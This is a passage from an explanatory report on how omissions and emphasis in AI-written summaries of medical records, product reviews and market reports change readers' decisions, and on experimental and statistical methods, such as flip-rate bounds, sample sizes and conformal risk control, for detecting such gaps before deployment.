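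These correlations relate each ROUGE score to the recommendation made from the summary, not to the difference between that recommendation and the one made from the vignette. They therefore don't show how well ROUGE identifies summaries that change decisions. A mild case might be both easy to retell accurately and suitable for home care, which would produce the same correlation even if summary quality had no effect on the recommendation.

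The study also did not score the recommendations as right or wrong, and some of the tests that students no longer ordered may have been unnecessary. About a third of the students were in their first two years of medical school, and experienced doctors might have noticed more gaps or been less affected by the format. The study is good evidence that machine-made retellings of a case can change what medical students recommend, but weak evidence about how much of the change comes from omissions.

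### Product reviews with a changed tone

A summary's tone can also change decisions. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, asked people whether they would buy products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Participants said yes in 52% of cases after reading the original customer reviews and in 84% after reading summaries by language models. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading the summaries.

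In relative terms, people were about 62% more likely to buy. The paper's figure of "32% more likely" is the gap in percentage points.

*How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, UC San Diego's announcement of the study, reports that only 70 people took part. The reported chi-squared statistic of 78 implies they made roughly 660 decisions, or nine or ten each. A standard chi-squared test treats these decisions as unrelated, which overstates the certainty, but a gap this large would probably remain statistically significant under a stricter test.

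The more important limitation is that the researchers chose summaries with extreme changes of tone. In every example, the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, reports that four models did this in only about 4% of their summaries of product reviews. They more often made a positive review neutral, in 6% to 21% of summaries.

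If each of those 4% raised purchases by 32 percentage points, the average effect across all summaries would be just over one point, and summaries that toned down praise could cancel that increase. The experiment shows that a badly distorted summary can have a large effect on a shopper, but not that summaries in general make people buy more.

A model can make a mixed review sound positive by leaving out complaints, softening them, or putting the praise first. The experiment did not test these changes separately. It also had no group that read summaries with the same tone as the original reviews, so part of the difference may have come from reading a summary instead of the original review.

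A change of tone is not always a mistake. In one published example, a customer praised a tablet's apps and speed, complained about its storage and battery, and decided to return it. GPT-3.5's summary included the main complaints and the return but left out the tablet's speed and the customer's remark that they still enjoyed it most of the time. The researchers' classifier labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. Someone deciding whether to buy the tablet could reasonably find the negative version more useful, because the customer had decided to return it.

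A peer reviewer suggested that human summaries might change the tone just as often, and Alessa and colleagues agreed that they could not tell from their study whether the models were better or worse than people.

### Emphasis without hidden facts

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested what happens when the information missing from a summary is on the same page. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had 12 results, with four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral.

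Some pages also had a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. All the information in the summaries was also in the search results.

Seeing a summary moved people's attitudes towards its position by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale, compared with seeing no summary. Summaries about harms also lowered people's stated intention to consume the product by about 0.35 points, but summaries about benefits had no clear effect on intentions. A summary at the top of the page affected attitudes slightly more than one in the middle, but placement made no clear difference to intentions.

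People who saw a summary spent about as long on the page as those who did not, so they may have read it instead of some of the results, or read everything and given more weight to the points the summary repeated. In either case, the effect persisted even though the other side was available. Similarly, the students who read one side's legal arguments leaned towards that side despite knowing there was another.

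The summaries were deliberately one-sided, and people reported opinions and intentions instead of making real choices, so the study can't be used to estimate how often ordinary search summaries change what people do. But it shows that emphasis can shift opinions even when every fact is still on the page.

This makes the other experiments harder to interpret. Neither the medical study nor the shopping study varied whether a fact was included while keeping tone, order and emphasis the same, so some or all of the shift in each could have occurred even if the summaries had included every important fact.

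### Can a model stand in for a human reader?

Experiments with people are expensive. Gourabathina and colleagues paid their students $60 an hour, and each text took about five minutes. At that rate, three readings of all 800 texts would cost about $12,000. A developer could not repeat this after every change to a summariser, which is a good reason to use a model as the reader.

Huang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, propose using models as the standard readers in tests of this kind. They argue that human investors differ in expertise, bias and risk tolerance, which makes results hard to reproduce. A model with fixed settings should make the same decision each time. But in their experiment, people and models did best with different texts.

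Three experienced human investors and three models used daily market reports to choose stocks they predicted would rise or fall. Morning briefs covered the previous day and overnight news, and closing reports analysed the day's trading. Some reports were transcripts of journalists on financial news channels. GPT-4o wrote two versions of the others from news articles and market data. One covered stocks with notable trading activity, and the other covered companies the journalists had mentioned.

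The investors could not look anything up and traded only the stocks they felt confident about. The table shows the average accuracy of the three people and the three models.

| Report | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Morning brief by journalists | 37% | 42% |
| Morning brief by GPT-4o, active stocks | 46% | 45% |
| Morning brief by GPT-4o, journalists' companies | 46% | 45% |
| Closing report by journalists | 47% | 62% |
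| Closing report by GPT-4o, active stocks | 58% | 56% |
| Closing report by GPT-4o, journalists' companies | 55% | 58% |

For closing reports, the models were most accurate with the journalists' version, which was the worst version for people. A developer who relied on tests with models would therefore have chosen the wrong report for human investors.

This result is fragile because it comes from only three people. The 58% depends on one investor who was right 75% of the time, while the other two did no better on average with that version than with the journalists' report. The last row is more consistent, since all three people were more accurate with GPT-4o's report on the journalists' companies than with the journalists' report, and all three models were less accurate with it.

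The people and models also chose different trades. With the journalists' closing reports, the models made an average of 8.6 trades and the people 3.6, so the models may have been right about stocks that the people never considered. The study can't show the effect of omissions, because GPT-4o's reports were not summaries of the journalists' reports. It does show that when one text helps a model more than another, people may not get the same advantage.

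If Gourabathina and colleagues had used only models as readers in the medical study, they would have concluded that the summaries made little difference on average. One possible reason is that the models were very cautious. In the study's other sets of cases, they almost always recommended resources and almost never recommended home care. A model that orders tests for everyone will order them whether or not the summary mentions a worrying symptom, so its flip rate will be zero.

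A low flip rate is therefore reassuring only if the model's decision depends on the facts in the source. Researchers can check this by removing an important fact from the source and seeing whether the decision changes. The small model in Liu and Liu's experiment would have failed this check with the longest reports.

Model readers can also produce false alarms. In another part of the medical study, Gourabathina and colleagues changed the patient's gender or removed references to it, and reworded messages to sound uncertain or more expressive, intending to keep the medical content the same. The students' recommendations were more stable than the models' under nearly all of these changes. A model might therefore change its decision because of a summary's wording when a person would not.

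People and models often disagree even about the original text. The students' majority answer about home care matched the models' majority answer for 90% of the exam and skin-case vignettes, but for only 54% of a set of health questions from Reddit and 38% of a set of messages from cancer patients. If a doctor would send a patient home after reading the full record and a model would not, a summary that changes the model's decision may have no effect on the doctor's.

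Model readers are still a practical way to find summaries that deserve a closer look, because they can read thousands of them. But their flip rates are not estimates of how often people's decisions would change, unless someone has tested both models and people on the same summaries.

The medical students and the investors also had to decide from the text alone, so their results don't show how often readers would find a missing fact in practice.

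The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may decide more like experts. But more capable models will not necessarily be better substitutes for people. If a summary leaves out a patient's heart failure but lists a diuretic, a strong model may infer the diagnosis and decide as it would from the full record. A hurried doctor may not infer it, and the model's unchanged decision would not reveal the omission.

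## How can an experiment tie a changed decision to a particular omission?

To show that a missing fact changed a decision, researchers have to add or remove that fact and keep the rest of the summary the same. Take the summary that described a patient's fatigue and dizziness but left out her trip to Vermont. The researchers want to know whether doctors would have tested her for Lyme disease if the summary had mentioned the trip.

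### Building the versions

The first step is to fix the decision and its options before anyone reads a summary. *Measuring clinical uncertainty and equipoise by applying the agreement study methodology* (Fahed, Darsaut and colleagues, 2020) recommends predefined options and suggests trying the questions on a few clinicians first. It notes that doctors agree less often when they have more options, so a yes-or-no question gives the clearest result. But asking "Would you test for Lyme disease?" would remind doctors of a disease they might not have considered. It is safer to offer a list of ten common tests and decide in advance to analyse only the answer about Lyme disease.

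The researchers then list the source's facts, mark the ones the summary omits, and check that nothing else in the summary hints at the fact they want to test. From one summary, they make three versions:

1. The original summary.
2. The same summary with the line "Last month she returned from a trip to the mountains of Vermont."
3. The same summary with the line "Last month she started a new part-time job at the local library."

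The third version adds a placebo line, because any extra line makes a summary longer and may change how carefully someone reads it. Lee and colleagues restored boilerplate and random facts for the same reason. The main comparison is between the second and third versions, since both have an extra line. The original summary is still useful for checking whether the placebo itself has an effect.

The two added lines should be equally long and appear in the same place. The placebo line should also be true and irrelevant to the decision. A line about new glasses would be a poor placebo because a doctor might connect the glasses with the dizziness.

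*How do specialist surgeons treat the atrophic tooth gap?* used a similar method to study how surgeons choose treatments. A random generator set two facts in each written case, such as whether the patient was taking bisphosphonates (drugs that affect bone) and whether the patient was afraid of surgery. The versions therefore described different patients, whereas an omission experiment keeps the patient the same and changes only what the reader learns about her.

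Testing four versions of a summary, with neither fact, each fact alone, and both, also helps when omissions interact. An experiment that only restored the profit warning and the large contract together to the investor's summary would show no effect, although either fact alone would change her decision.

Finally, the researchers assign readers to versions at random. If there are several cases, each should appear equally often in every version, so easy cases don't collect in one group. *Impact of a Prescription Support Tool to Improve Adherence to the Guidelines* describes a trial that did this with 30 written cases, three for each doctor.

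### One version per reader

If each doctor reads one version, the researchers learn what share of each group orders the Lyme test, but not which doctors would have decided differently with the other version. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a website test in which half the users shown each version click. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped everyone who would have clicked on the old version and persuaded everyone who wouldn't have.

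Let p1 be the share of doctors who order the test when the summary mentions the trip, p0 the share who order it with the placebo, and b the share who would order it either way. The doctors who flip are those who would order the test with only one of the versions:

Share who flip = (p1 − b) + (p0 − b) = p1 + p0 − 2b

The experiment doesn't reveal b, but b can't be larger than the smaller of p1 and p0. It also can't be smaller than zero or than p1 + p0 − 1. These limits give:

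|p1 − p0| ≤ share who flip ≤ min(p1 + p0, 2 − p1 − p0)

If 15% of doctors order the test after reading about the trip and 10% order it after reading the placebo, then between 5% and 25% of doctors would decide differently depending on which they read. If half of each group orders the test, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Recruiting more doctors makes p1 and p0 more precise but does not bring the two limits together, whereas knowing more about the doctors can. Suppose half of them work where Lyme disease is common and always test for it, and the other half never do. Overall, 50% order the test with either version, which is consistent with any flip rate from 0% to 100%. But with either version, 100% of the first group and 0% of the second order it, so nobody flips. Kallus shows how to calculate the tightest possible limits from such characteristics.

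*Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) notes that the limits are reached only in extreme situations. Common sense may also rule out part of the range. Hearing about Vermont is very unlikely to make a doctor decide against testing for Lyme disease. If the fact can change decisions in only one direction, the flip rate equals the difference between the groups. That assumption is less safe for a caveat in a company report, which could make one investor cautious and reassure another that the managers are honest.

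The upper limit includes doctors who would have changed their minds anyway, but the lower limit excludes them because ordinary inconsistency affects both groups alike. A difference between the groups that is too large to be chance is therefore good evidence that the fact changed some decisions.

### Both versions for each reader

Showing each doctor both versions reveals which doctors change their decisions, but the first reading can affect the second. A doctor who reads about Vermont first may remember the trip when the next summary leaves it out, or may repeat the first answer to seem consistent. A doctor who reads the placebo first may notice the new line about Vermont and guess what the study is about.

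Radiologists face the same problem when they compare two ways of displaying a scan. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, examined 68 experiments in which memory could have affected the results. In 46 of them, the researchers left a gap between viewings, and the median gap was 14 days. One earlier study found that readers had no conscious memory of the images after 50 days. A written case with an unusual detail may be easier to remember than one scan among dozens.

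The usual remedy is to have half the readers start with each version, but this works only if the first version shifts the second decision by the same average amount in both orders. If the amounts differ, Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that averaging the two rounds gives the true effect plus half the difference.

Suppose mentioning the trip raises the share of doctors who order the test by 40 percentage points. Suppose also that when doctors who read about the trip first go on to read the placebo, their memory of the trip raises the share who order the test by 20 points, while reading the placebo first has no effect on the second round. The measured effect is then 40 points in the first round but only 20 in the second, for an average of 30. The first-round result is correct because each doctor has read only one version by then.

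Some researchers run a statistical test for such traces and combine the rounds if they find none. Liu and Zhang advise against this because the test is generally less sensitive than the test for the effect itself. When they altered data from a real survey to create a difference between the two orders, the test did not detect it. They recommend explaining why the traces should be equal and reporting how large a difference would overturn the conclusion.

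A small bias can be worth accepting for a more precise estimate. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports six survey experiments with 13,163 American adults, in which measuring people's opinions twice shrank the estimated effects by about 20% but roughly halved the standard errors. Halving them while measuring opinions only once would take about four times as many people. With those figures, measuring twice gives the more accurate estimate on average unless the true effect is more than about four times the standard error from measuring once.

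The surveys covered opinions on subjects such as welfare spending, and three of the six experiments only changed the wording of a question. The bias could be much larger in an omission experiment, because someone who has learned that a patient went to Vermont can't unlearn it. A good compromise is to have each doctor read many cases, some with the important fact and some with the placebo, but never the same case twice. This balances out differences between doctors without relying on them to forget, although it can't show whether the fact changed a particular doctor's decision on a particular case.

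### What paired decisions reveal

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested an AI system that answers medical questions and cites its sources. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions, then saw the system's answers and could change their own. The study did not involve summaries, but it shows the benefit of comparing each person's decisions before and after they see an AI's output.

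| | Right after seeing the AI's answer | Wrong after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong at first | 110 | 105 |

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Those two percentages are consistent with anywhere from 11.8% to 46.6% of answers having changed between right and wrong. The paired answers show that 18.1% did, including 23 that physicians changed from right to wrong.

All the physicians first answered alone, so some may have changed their answers because they had a second chance to think. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate this from the effect of the AI.

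A placebo would solve the problem in an omission experiment. Doctors could decide from the original summary, then see one more line and confirm or change their decision. Half would see the trip to Vermont, and the other half would see the library job as a placebo. Any extra changes in the Vermont group would be due to the trip. The doctors are supposed to know what they read before, so remembering it is not a problem. But a fact shown alone gets more attention than one in the middle of a summary, and some doctors may stick to their first answer.

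Researchers should also compare decisions patient by patient. In *Oncotype DX results increase concordance in adjuvant chemotherapy recommendations*, oncologists recommended for or against chemotherapy before and after seeing the result of a test of gene activity in the tumour. The oncologists' rate of disagreement fell from 27% to 7%. A test result can favour chemotherapy for some patients and count against it for others, so leaving it out of a summary could reverse many decisions without changing the share of patients who get chemotherapy.

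### How often experts reverse themselves

When readers see both versions, the researchers need to know, for comparison, how often readers change their decisions after reading the same source twice. The two readings should be several weeks apart, with the cases in a different order, to limit the effect of memory.

In *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022) analysed two sets of repeated diagnoses. In one, 102 radiologists read up to 109 mammograms twice, three to nine months apart, and the median radiologist changed 21% of the diagnoses. In the other, 13 physicians read 300 images of the lower spine twice and changed about 13% of their diagnoses. Both rates are well above the noise floors that Lee and colleagues found for model readers.

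On some tasks, people change fewer of their decisions when they see the same material twice. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists judged on two consecutive days whether the same samples passed a cut-off. They reversed 4.1% of judgements at one cut-off and 8.6% at another. They were being trained to apply a common standard, and may have remembered some samples from the day before.

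Decisions about what to do with a patient can be less stable. In *Preliminary accuracy, inter- and intra-rater reliability of a 4-point cervical artery dissection decision tool*, five raters decided twice whether to refer each of 40 patients with a possible tear in a neck artery. The most consistent rater reversed about 2% of the decisions and the least consistent reversed 25%. In a study by Fahed and colleagues, doctors decided whether each of 41 stroke patients should have a clot removed. Twenty of the doctors answered twice, and for seven patients, at least five of those 20 changed their decision.

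Low agreement between readers usually means a high noise floor. If a share P of doctors would say yes to a case, the chance that two doctors picked at random disagree is:

Chance of disagreement = 2 × P × (1 − P)

Two doctors chosen at random would disagree 9.5% of the time when 95% of doctors would say yes, and 50% of the time when doctors are evenly divided. Litvinova and colleagues derive the same formula for one expert who decides twice, but they assume that all experts are alike. In the stroke study, neurologists differed widely, and the share of patients they chose for clot removal ranged from 30% to 90%. A doctor who nearly always says yes adds to the disagreement between doctors but seldom reverses a decision, so the formula tends to overestimate how often one doctor will reverse a decision.

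The general pattern still held in the diagnostic data. The more the experts disagreed about an image, the more often each one changed their own diagnosis on a second reading. A floor measured on easy cases would therefore be too low for hard ones, and ordinary changes of mind would be mistaken for the effect of a missing fact.

### How many readers an experiment needs

With one version per reader, the standard approximation is:

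Readers per group = 7.85 × [p1 × (1 − p1) + p0 × (1 − p0)] ÷ (p1 − p0)²

The 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and 5% significance. Such an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the given size, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none.

| Say yes without the fact | Say yes with the fact | Readers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | about 60 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |
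| 50% | 55% | about 1,560 |
| 5% | 6% | about 8,150 |

Small effects are expensive to detect. Gourabathina and colleagues paid about $5 per text. At that price, distinguishing 10% from 15% would cost about $6,800, and distinguishing 5% from 6% would cost about $81,500. Disagreement among readers also raises the cost, because detecting a five-point difference takes more than twice as many readers when they are evenly divided as when most of them say no.

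Showing both versions to each reader can reduce the number of readers needed. Detecting a change from 10% to 15% would then take 155 readers in total if only 5% decide differently between the two versions, or 780 if 25% do, compared with 1,360 otherwise. A high noise floor increases the number needed.

These figures assume that each reader judges only one case. Having each doctor judge 20 cases is more practical, but a cautious doctor will tend to order more tests in all of them, so the 20 decisions contain less information than decisions by 20 different doctors. If every doctor stays in one group, the researchers have to multiply the number of decisions by:

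1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of decisions per reader and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same reader. With 20 decisions per reader and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. The 680 decisions per group rise to about 1,330, which 67 doctors could provide. If each doctor instead reads some cases with the fact and others with the placebo, the doctor's caution affects both groups and mostly cancels out.

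Extra readers can't make up for a shortage of cases. If 680 doctors in each group read about one patient, the result shows whether omitting her trip to Vermont changes decisions about her, but not how often omitting travel changes decisions in general. Fahed and colleagues suggest at least 10 raters and 30 to 50 patients for studies of agreement on yes-or-no questions. With 10 raters, that gives 300 to 500 decisions, too few to detect a change from 10% to 15%.

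The usual formulas for testing a difference are unreliable with very few readers. *CARE* had three clinicians review summaries with and without the tool's help. It tested the difference by reshuffling the "with" and "without" labels within each clinician's reviews and checking how often the reshuffled labels produced a difference at least as large. This avoids some statistical assumptions, but results from three clinicians are still weak evidence of how others would behave.

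### When experts disagree about the full source

Researchers can tie a changed decision to an omission without knowing which decision was right. If more doctors order a Lyme test when they know about the trip, knowing about it changed some decisions, whether or not the test was a good idea. But to say that the omission did harm, researchers need a standard for the right decision, and experts who have read the full source may not agree on one. In the stroke study, at least a third of the doctors disagreed with their colleagues about more than a third of the patients.

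One expert's decision is a poor standard for judging another's. In *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes*, obstetricians worked through written versions of real emergencies. The steps they chose closely matched the recorded care in 72% of the cases they had managed themselves, but in only 42% of those their colleagues had managed. Scoring them against a colleague's decisions would have counted much of their normal practice as error.

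A majority vote is better but can also be wrong. In Litvinova and colleagues' data, patient follow-up established the correct diagnosis, and most experts had missed it for some images. Where researchers know the outcome, they should use it as the standard. Otherwise they can use the level of disagreement among doctors. If 60% of doctors would operate after reading the full record, about 60% should also do so after reading the summary. This treats both choices as reasonable, but it can miss changed decisions that cancel out in opposite directions.

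An experiment can also give partial credit for decisions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), critical care physicians chose from a grid of treatments, and experts had rated the quality of each choice. With such ratings, a reader who picks the second-best treatment scores higher than one who picks a dangerous one.

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) scores decisions against published guidelines instead of votes. Nine primary care physicians followed the guidelines 50.5% of the time unaided and 70.0% after seeing an AI system's recommendations. When unaided, they fell short mostly by leaving out tests, treatments or safety checks. Guidelines make scoring consistent, but a doctor may have a good reason to skip a recommended test, such as its cost, so a lower score does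 not always mean a worse decision.

The choice of cases also affects the result. In the stroke study, about a third of the patients were clear candidates for clot removal, a third were clearly unsuitable, and a third were uncertain. An omission experiment could use the same mix to test whether a missing fact changes decisions only in uncertain cases. The overall flip rate would then apply only to that mix of patients, because uncertain cases may be rarer in an ordinary hospital.

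### Using models to choose which facts to test

Testing every omission on people is rarely possible. If a summary leaves out ten facts, testing each one against a shared placebo group, with 680 readers in every group, would take about 7,500 readings for one patient. The researchers would also have up to a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent effect even if none of the ten facts mattered.

Researchers can use models as readers to narrow down which facts to test on people. They have several models decide repeatedly from each version, rank the facts by how much each one changes the models' probabilities compared with the placebo, and then test the highest-ranked facts on people. Using probabilities helps identify facts that nearly change a decision. Repetition is needed because models' decisions, like people's, vary even when the text stays the same. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines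 and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, the results were the same in all three runs for only 61 of 90 combinations of a case and a guideline.

This screening may discard facts that only people react to. A surgeon may hesitate to operate on a patient who is afraid of surgery, while a model that looks only at the medical reasons for operating may not. The medical students in Gourabathina and colleagues' study changed their recommendations when the models' averages barely shifted. We don't yet know how well models predict which omissions people will react to.

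Researchers can estimate how much they are missing by also testing a random sample of the facts that the models ranked low. If there are 300 such facts and tests of 30 of them on people find no effect, up to about 10% of the 300 could still matter at 95% confidence, and somewhat more allowing for effects that the tests failed to detect. Testing the 30 facts would take only about 3,600 readings if researchers looked only for large effects, such as a change from 10% to 30%. Clinicians could also nominate facts for testing, which would take less work but would miss anything that they and the models both overlook.

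## Can tests before deployment find the gaps that matter?

Tests before deployment can find most of the omissions that affect a common decision, provided the testers know what that decision is. They are much worse at finding rare failures, and they can't find an omission that matters only for a decision nobody thought to test.

### A limit on the average error

Conformal risk control offers the strongest guarantee available. This statistical method uses labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps an average error rate below a chosen limit. To apply it to omissions, a developer needs a program that scores each source sentence by how likely it is to be an important omission. A reviewer then sees every sentence that scores above the threshold. Lowering the threshold shows the reviewer more of the important omissions but also gives them more to read.

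To set the threshold, people or a strong model first label the omissions in n documents. For each possible threshold, the developer works out each document's loss, which here is the share of its omissions that would stay hidden. The developer then picks the highest threshold that satisfies:

(sum of the n losses + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ limit

With 100 documents and a limit of 15%, the losses can add up to at most 14.15. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the next document, which is counted as if all its omissions stayed hidden. If that document comes from the same population as the labelled ones, its expected loss is at most 15%. This limit holds even if the scores are poor, but poor scores lower the threshold until the reviewer is reading most of the source.

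In *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025) use a related method to produce the summary itself, by copying every source sentence whose importance score reaches a threshold. For each labelled document, they find the highest threshold that keeps a required share of the important sentences, such as 80%. With 100 documents and a tolerated failure rate of 10%, they use the tenth lowest of these thresholds.

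A new document's threshold is equally likely to land in any of 101 positions among the thresholds of the other 100 documents. The chance that it lands below the tenth lowest, so that the summary keeps too few important sentences, is therefore 10/101, or 9.9%.

Kuwahara and colleagues point out that a doctor and a hospital administrator may disagree about which parts of a record are important. Each can label the same documents and get a separate threshold. But the guarantee covers only copied sentences, and a language model that then rewrites them as fluent prose may drop some. The labels can also cover too many sentences to be useful. In one of their collections, which contains conversations between doctors and patients, 81% of the sentences counted as important, so a summary that kept them all would be hardly shorter than the source.

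### The price of the guarantee

*CARE* works with summaries that a model has written in its own words. GPT-5-mini rates every source sentence five times each for importance and coverage. The reviewer sees the sentences that pass two thresholds, one for probably being important and one for probably being missing from the summary.

The developer has to set both thresholds together. When the researchers set the importance threshold first and then added a coverage threshold without recalibrating, the average share of omissions that stayed hidden ranged from 18.8% to 49.8% across collections, exceeding the 15% limit.

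For omissions, *CARE* therefore replaces the formula above with Learn-Then-Test. Before testing, the researchers put 441 pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the pairs that show the reviewer the most sentences. They test each pair in turn on the labelled documents and stop at the first one that fails. Of the pairs that passed, they use the one that shows the fewest sentences. This gives 95% confidence that, on average, at most 15% of a document's omissions stay hidden.

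The table gives the results for documents that the researchers had not used to set the thresholds.

| Source | Average length in sentences | Sentences shown to the reviewer | Omissions still hidden, on average | Documents with at least one hidden omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 8 | 26% | 2% | 3% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 52 | 29% | 6% | 12% |
| Hospital notes, public collection | 115 | 62% | 10% | 63% |
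| Biomedical articles | 169 | 72% | 7% | 56% |
| Hospital notes, private collection | 359 | 66% | 9% | 94% |

*CARE* met its limit everywhere, but for the three kinds of long document the reviewer had to read 62% to 72% of the source. Even then, at least one omission stayed hidden in 56% to 94% of documents. Long documents have many omissions, and the scores don't separate these well from other sentences. Sixteen documents sampled from the public hospital collection had about 17 labelled omissions each. At that rate, only about a fifth of the sentences shown to the reviewer would be omissions.

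Three clinicians tried the tool in 75 reviews, about half of them with its highlights. They found 50.4% of the labelled omissions without the highlights. With the highlights, the share brought to their attention rose to 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. But the 79.0% counts every omission that the tool displayed, including any that the clinician ignored. The share that the clinicians marked themselves rose only to 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance.

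The clinicians also edited the summaries, which lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points with or without the highlights. The tool therefore showed the reviewers more omissions without making the final summaries measurably more complete. All three clinicians were co-authors of the paper and used an earlier version of the tool.

### Labelled importance is not a changed decision

*CARE*'s limit applies to sentences that GPT-5 labelled as important, using a human-written summary as a guide. The labels therefore depend on what one writer chose to include, much like the salience scores in *OmitEHR*.

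One published example is a visit by a 58-year-old man with heart failure. The two labelled omissions were that he had no vision problems after a cataract operation and that he was doing well after that operation and the removal of a skin cancer. *CARE* showed the reviewer both, along with four lines that the summary already covered. Neither omission seems likely to change the treatment of his heart failure.

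Every omission also has the same weight. If a record has 20 omissions and *CARE* reveals 19 of them, the loss is 5%, even if the one still hidden is the penicillin allergy. The method could give more harmful omissions heavier weights, but the researchers had no clinically validated weights.

The result can change when people judge for themselves which omissions are important. Two clinicians separately labelled 15 of the doctor–patient conversations. By one clinician's labels, 6.7% of omissions stayed hidden, and by the other's, 21.0% did. The sample is small, but it shows that a tool can meet a 15% limit by one expert's labels and exceed it by another's.

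A developer could replace these labels with decisions, setting the loss to 1 if the hidden omissions would change the reader's decision and 0 otherwise. The basic form of conformal risk control doesn't allow this, because it requires that showing more sentences never increases the loss. An investor who knew about neither the profit warning nor the new contract might make the right decision, then change it if shown only the warning. Learn-Then-Test doesn't have this requirement. But the developer would still have to run an experiment with readers on every labelled document, which is probably affordable only with model readers.

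The guarantee also lapses when the documents change, for example because a hospital adopts a new note template or updates its summariser. The thresholds still held up fairly well when the researchers set them on one of the five collections and applied them to another. The average share of hidden omissions stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the other. Much of this success came from the procedure's caution, which had left a wide margin below the limit. The same models did the labelling and scoring in every collection, so the test doesn't show what happens when the models change.

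### Three hundred clean tests

*CARE* can't certify any thresholds with fewer than 19 labelled documents. If 15% of documents failed, a run of 19 without a failure would have a probability of 0.85¹⁹, or 4.6%, which is just low enough for 95% confidence. The same arithmetic limits any search for rare failures. If a share p of summaries fail, then:

Chance that n random tests find no failure = (1 − p)ⁿ

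If n test summaries produce no failures, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 tests with no failures, that limit is about 1%, which still allows up to about 1,000 failures in 100,000 summaries.

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only half, as unaided clinicians did in the *CARE* study, the limit after 300 clean tests is about 2%, or 2,000 failures in 100,000.

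Showing a lower failure rate takes far more work. To show that fewer than one summary in 10,000 fails, a developer would need to test 30,000 summaries and find no failures, assuming reviewers catch every failure, or 60,000 if they catch half. Each review took about 11 minutes in the *CARE* study, so 30,000 reviews would take more than 5,000 hours at that rate.

In the earlier example, 5% of patients have a penicillin allergy and a summariser omits one allergy in ten, so it fails on 0.5% of patients, or 500 in 100,000. A test of 300 random records would find no failures 22% of the time if reviewers caught every omission, and 47% of the time if they caught half.

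### Planting the facts that matter

A developer who already knows that allergies matter can select records that mention an allergy, or add one to records that don't, and check whether the summary includes it. The faulty summariser omits the allergy when summarising 10% of such records, so testing 29 of them would have a 95% chance of exposing the fault.

A clean result is also stronger evidence. If a summariser keeps the allergy in all 300 records, it probably loses fewer than 1% of allergies. Since only 5% of patients have an allergy, that is at most about 50 failures in 100,000 summaries, instead of 1,000. Reviewing is easier too, because the reviewer knows what to look for. Liu and Liu's experiment with company reports worked this way.

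A planted fact can be easier to summarise than a real one. A tester might write "The patient is allergic to penicillin", while the real record has "PCN – hives" in a list from nine years ago. Testers should therefore vary the fact's wording, position and number of mentions. They should also check that it fits the record, because there is some reason to leave out a planted allergy if the patient took a related antibiotic last year without trouble.

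Developers may also tune the summariser to pass the test. If they instruct it always to mention allergies, it will pass the allergy test, but in a summary of fixed length the extra line pushes out something else, which may not be one of the facts the testers planted. Testing with facts the developers have not seen gives a fairer result.

### Forecasting from a small sample

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from each test by estimating the probability that a request will make a model misbehave, instead of recording whether it did so once. A request that causes a failure one time in 1,000 will usually look harmless in a single test, but it matters if people send millions of similar requests.

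They then look at the ten requests with the highest probabilities and fit a straight line:

log(1/n) = a × ψ + b, where ψ = −log(−log p)

Here p is the failure probability that only one request in n reaches or exceeds, and a and b are the numbers that make the line fit. Extending the line forecasts how risky the worst request will be in a much larger set.

Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the single worst request were that close, and 34% were too low.

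A hospital could try the same with summaries. It would run the summariser many times on each of 900 records that mention an allergy, estimate how often the summary of each record omits it, and forecast the highest omission rates among 90,000 records. We don't know how well this would work, since omissions may not follow the same pattern as dangerous instructions. A factor of ten is also a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true rate of 0.1% or 10%.

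The method has two more important requirements. The test records have to resemble the ones summarized after deployment, and the tester has to define the failure beforehand. That definition has to name the kind of information lost, such as an allergy, because a tester can't check for the loss of "something that will turn out to matter."

### Questions that nobody asked

Suppose a hospital tests its summaries with cardiologists, surgeons and family doctors, and none of them needs the model number of a patient's pacemaker. The summariser leaves it out, and the summaries pass every test for completeness. Two years later, the manufacturer recalls one model, and a clerk searches the summaries for patients who have it. The clerk can't identify them because the summaries lack a detail that didn't matter until the recall.

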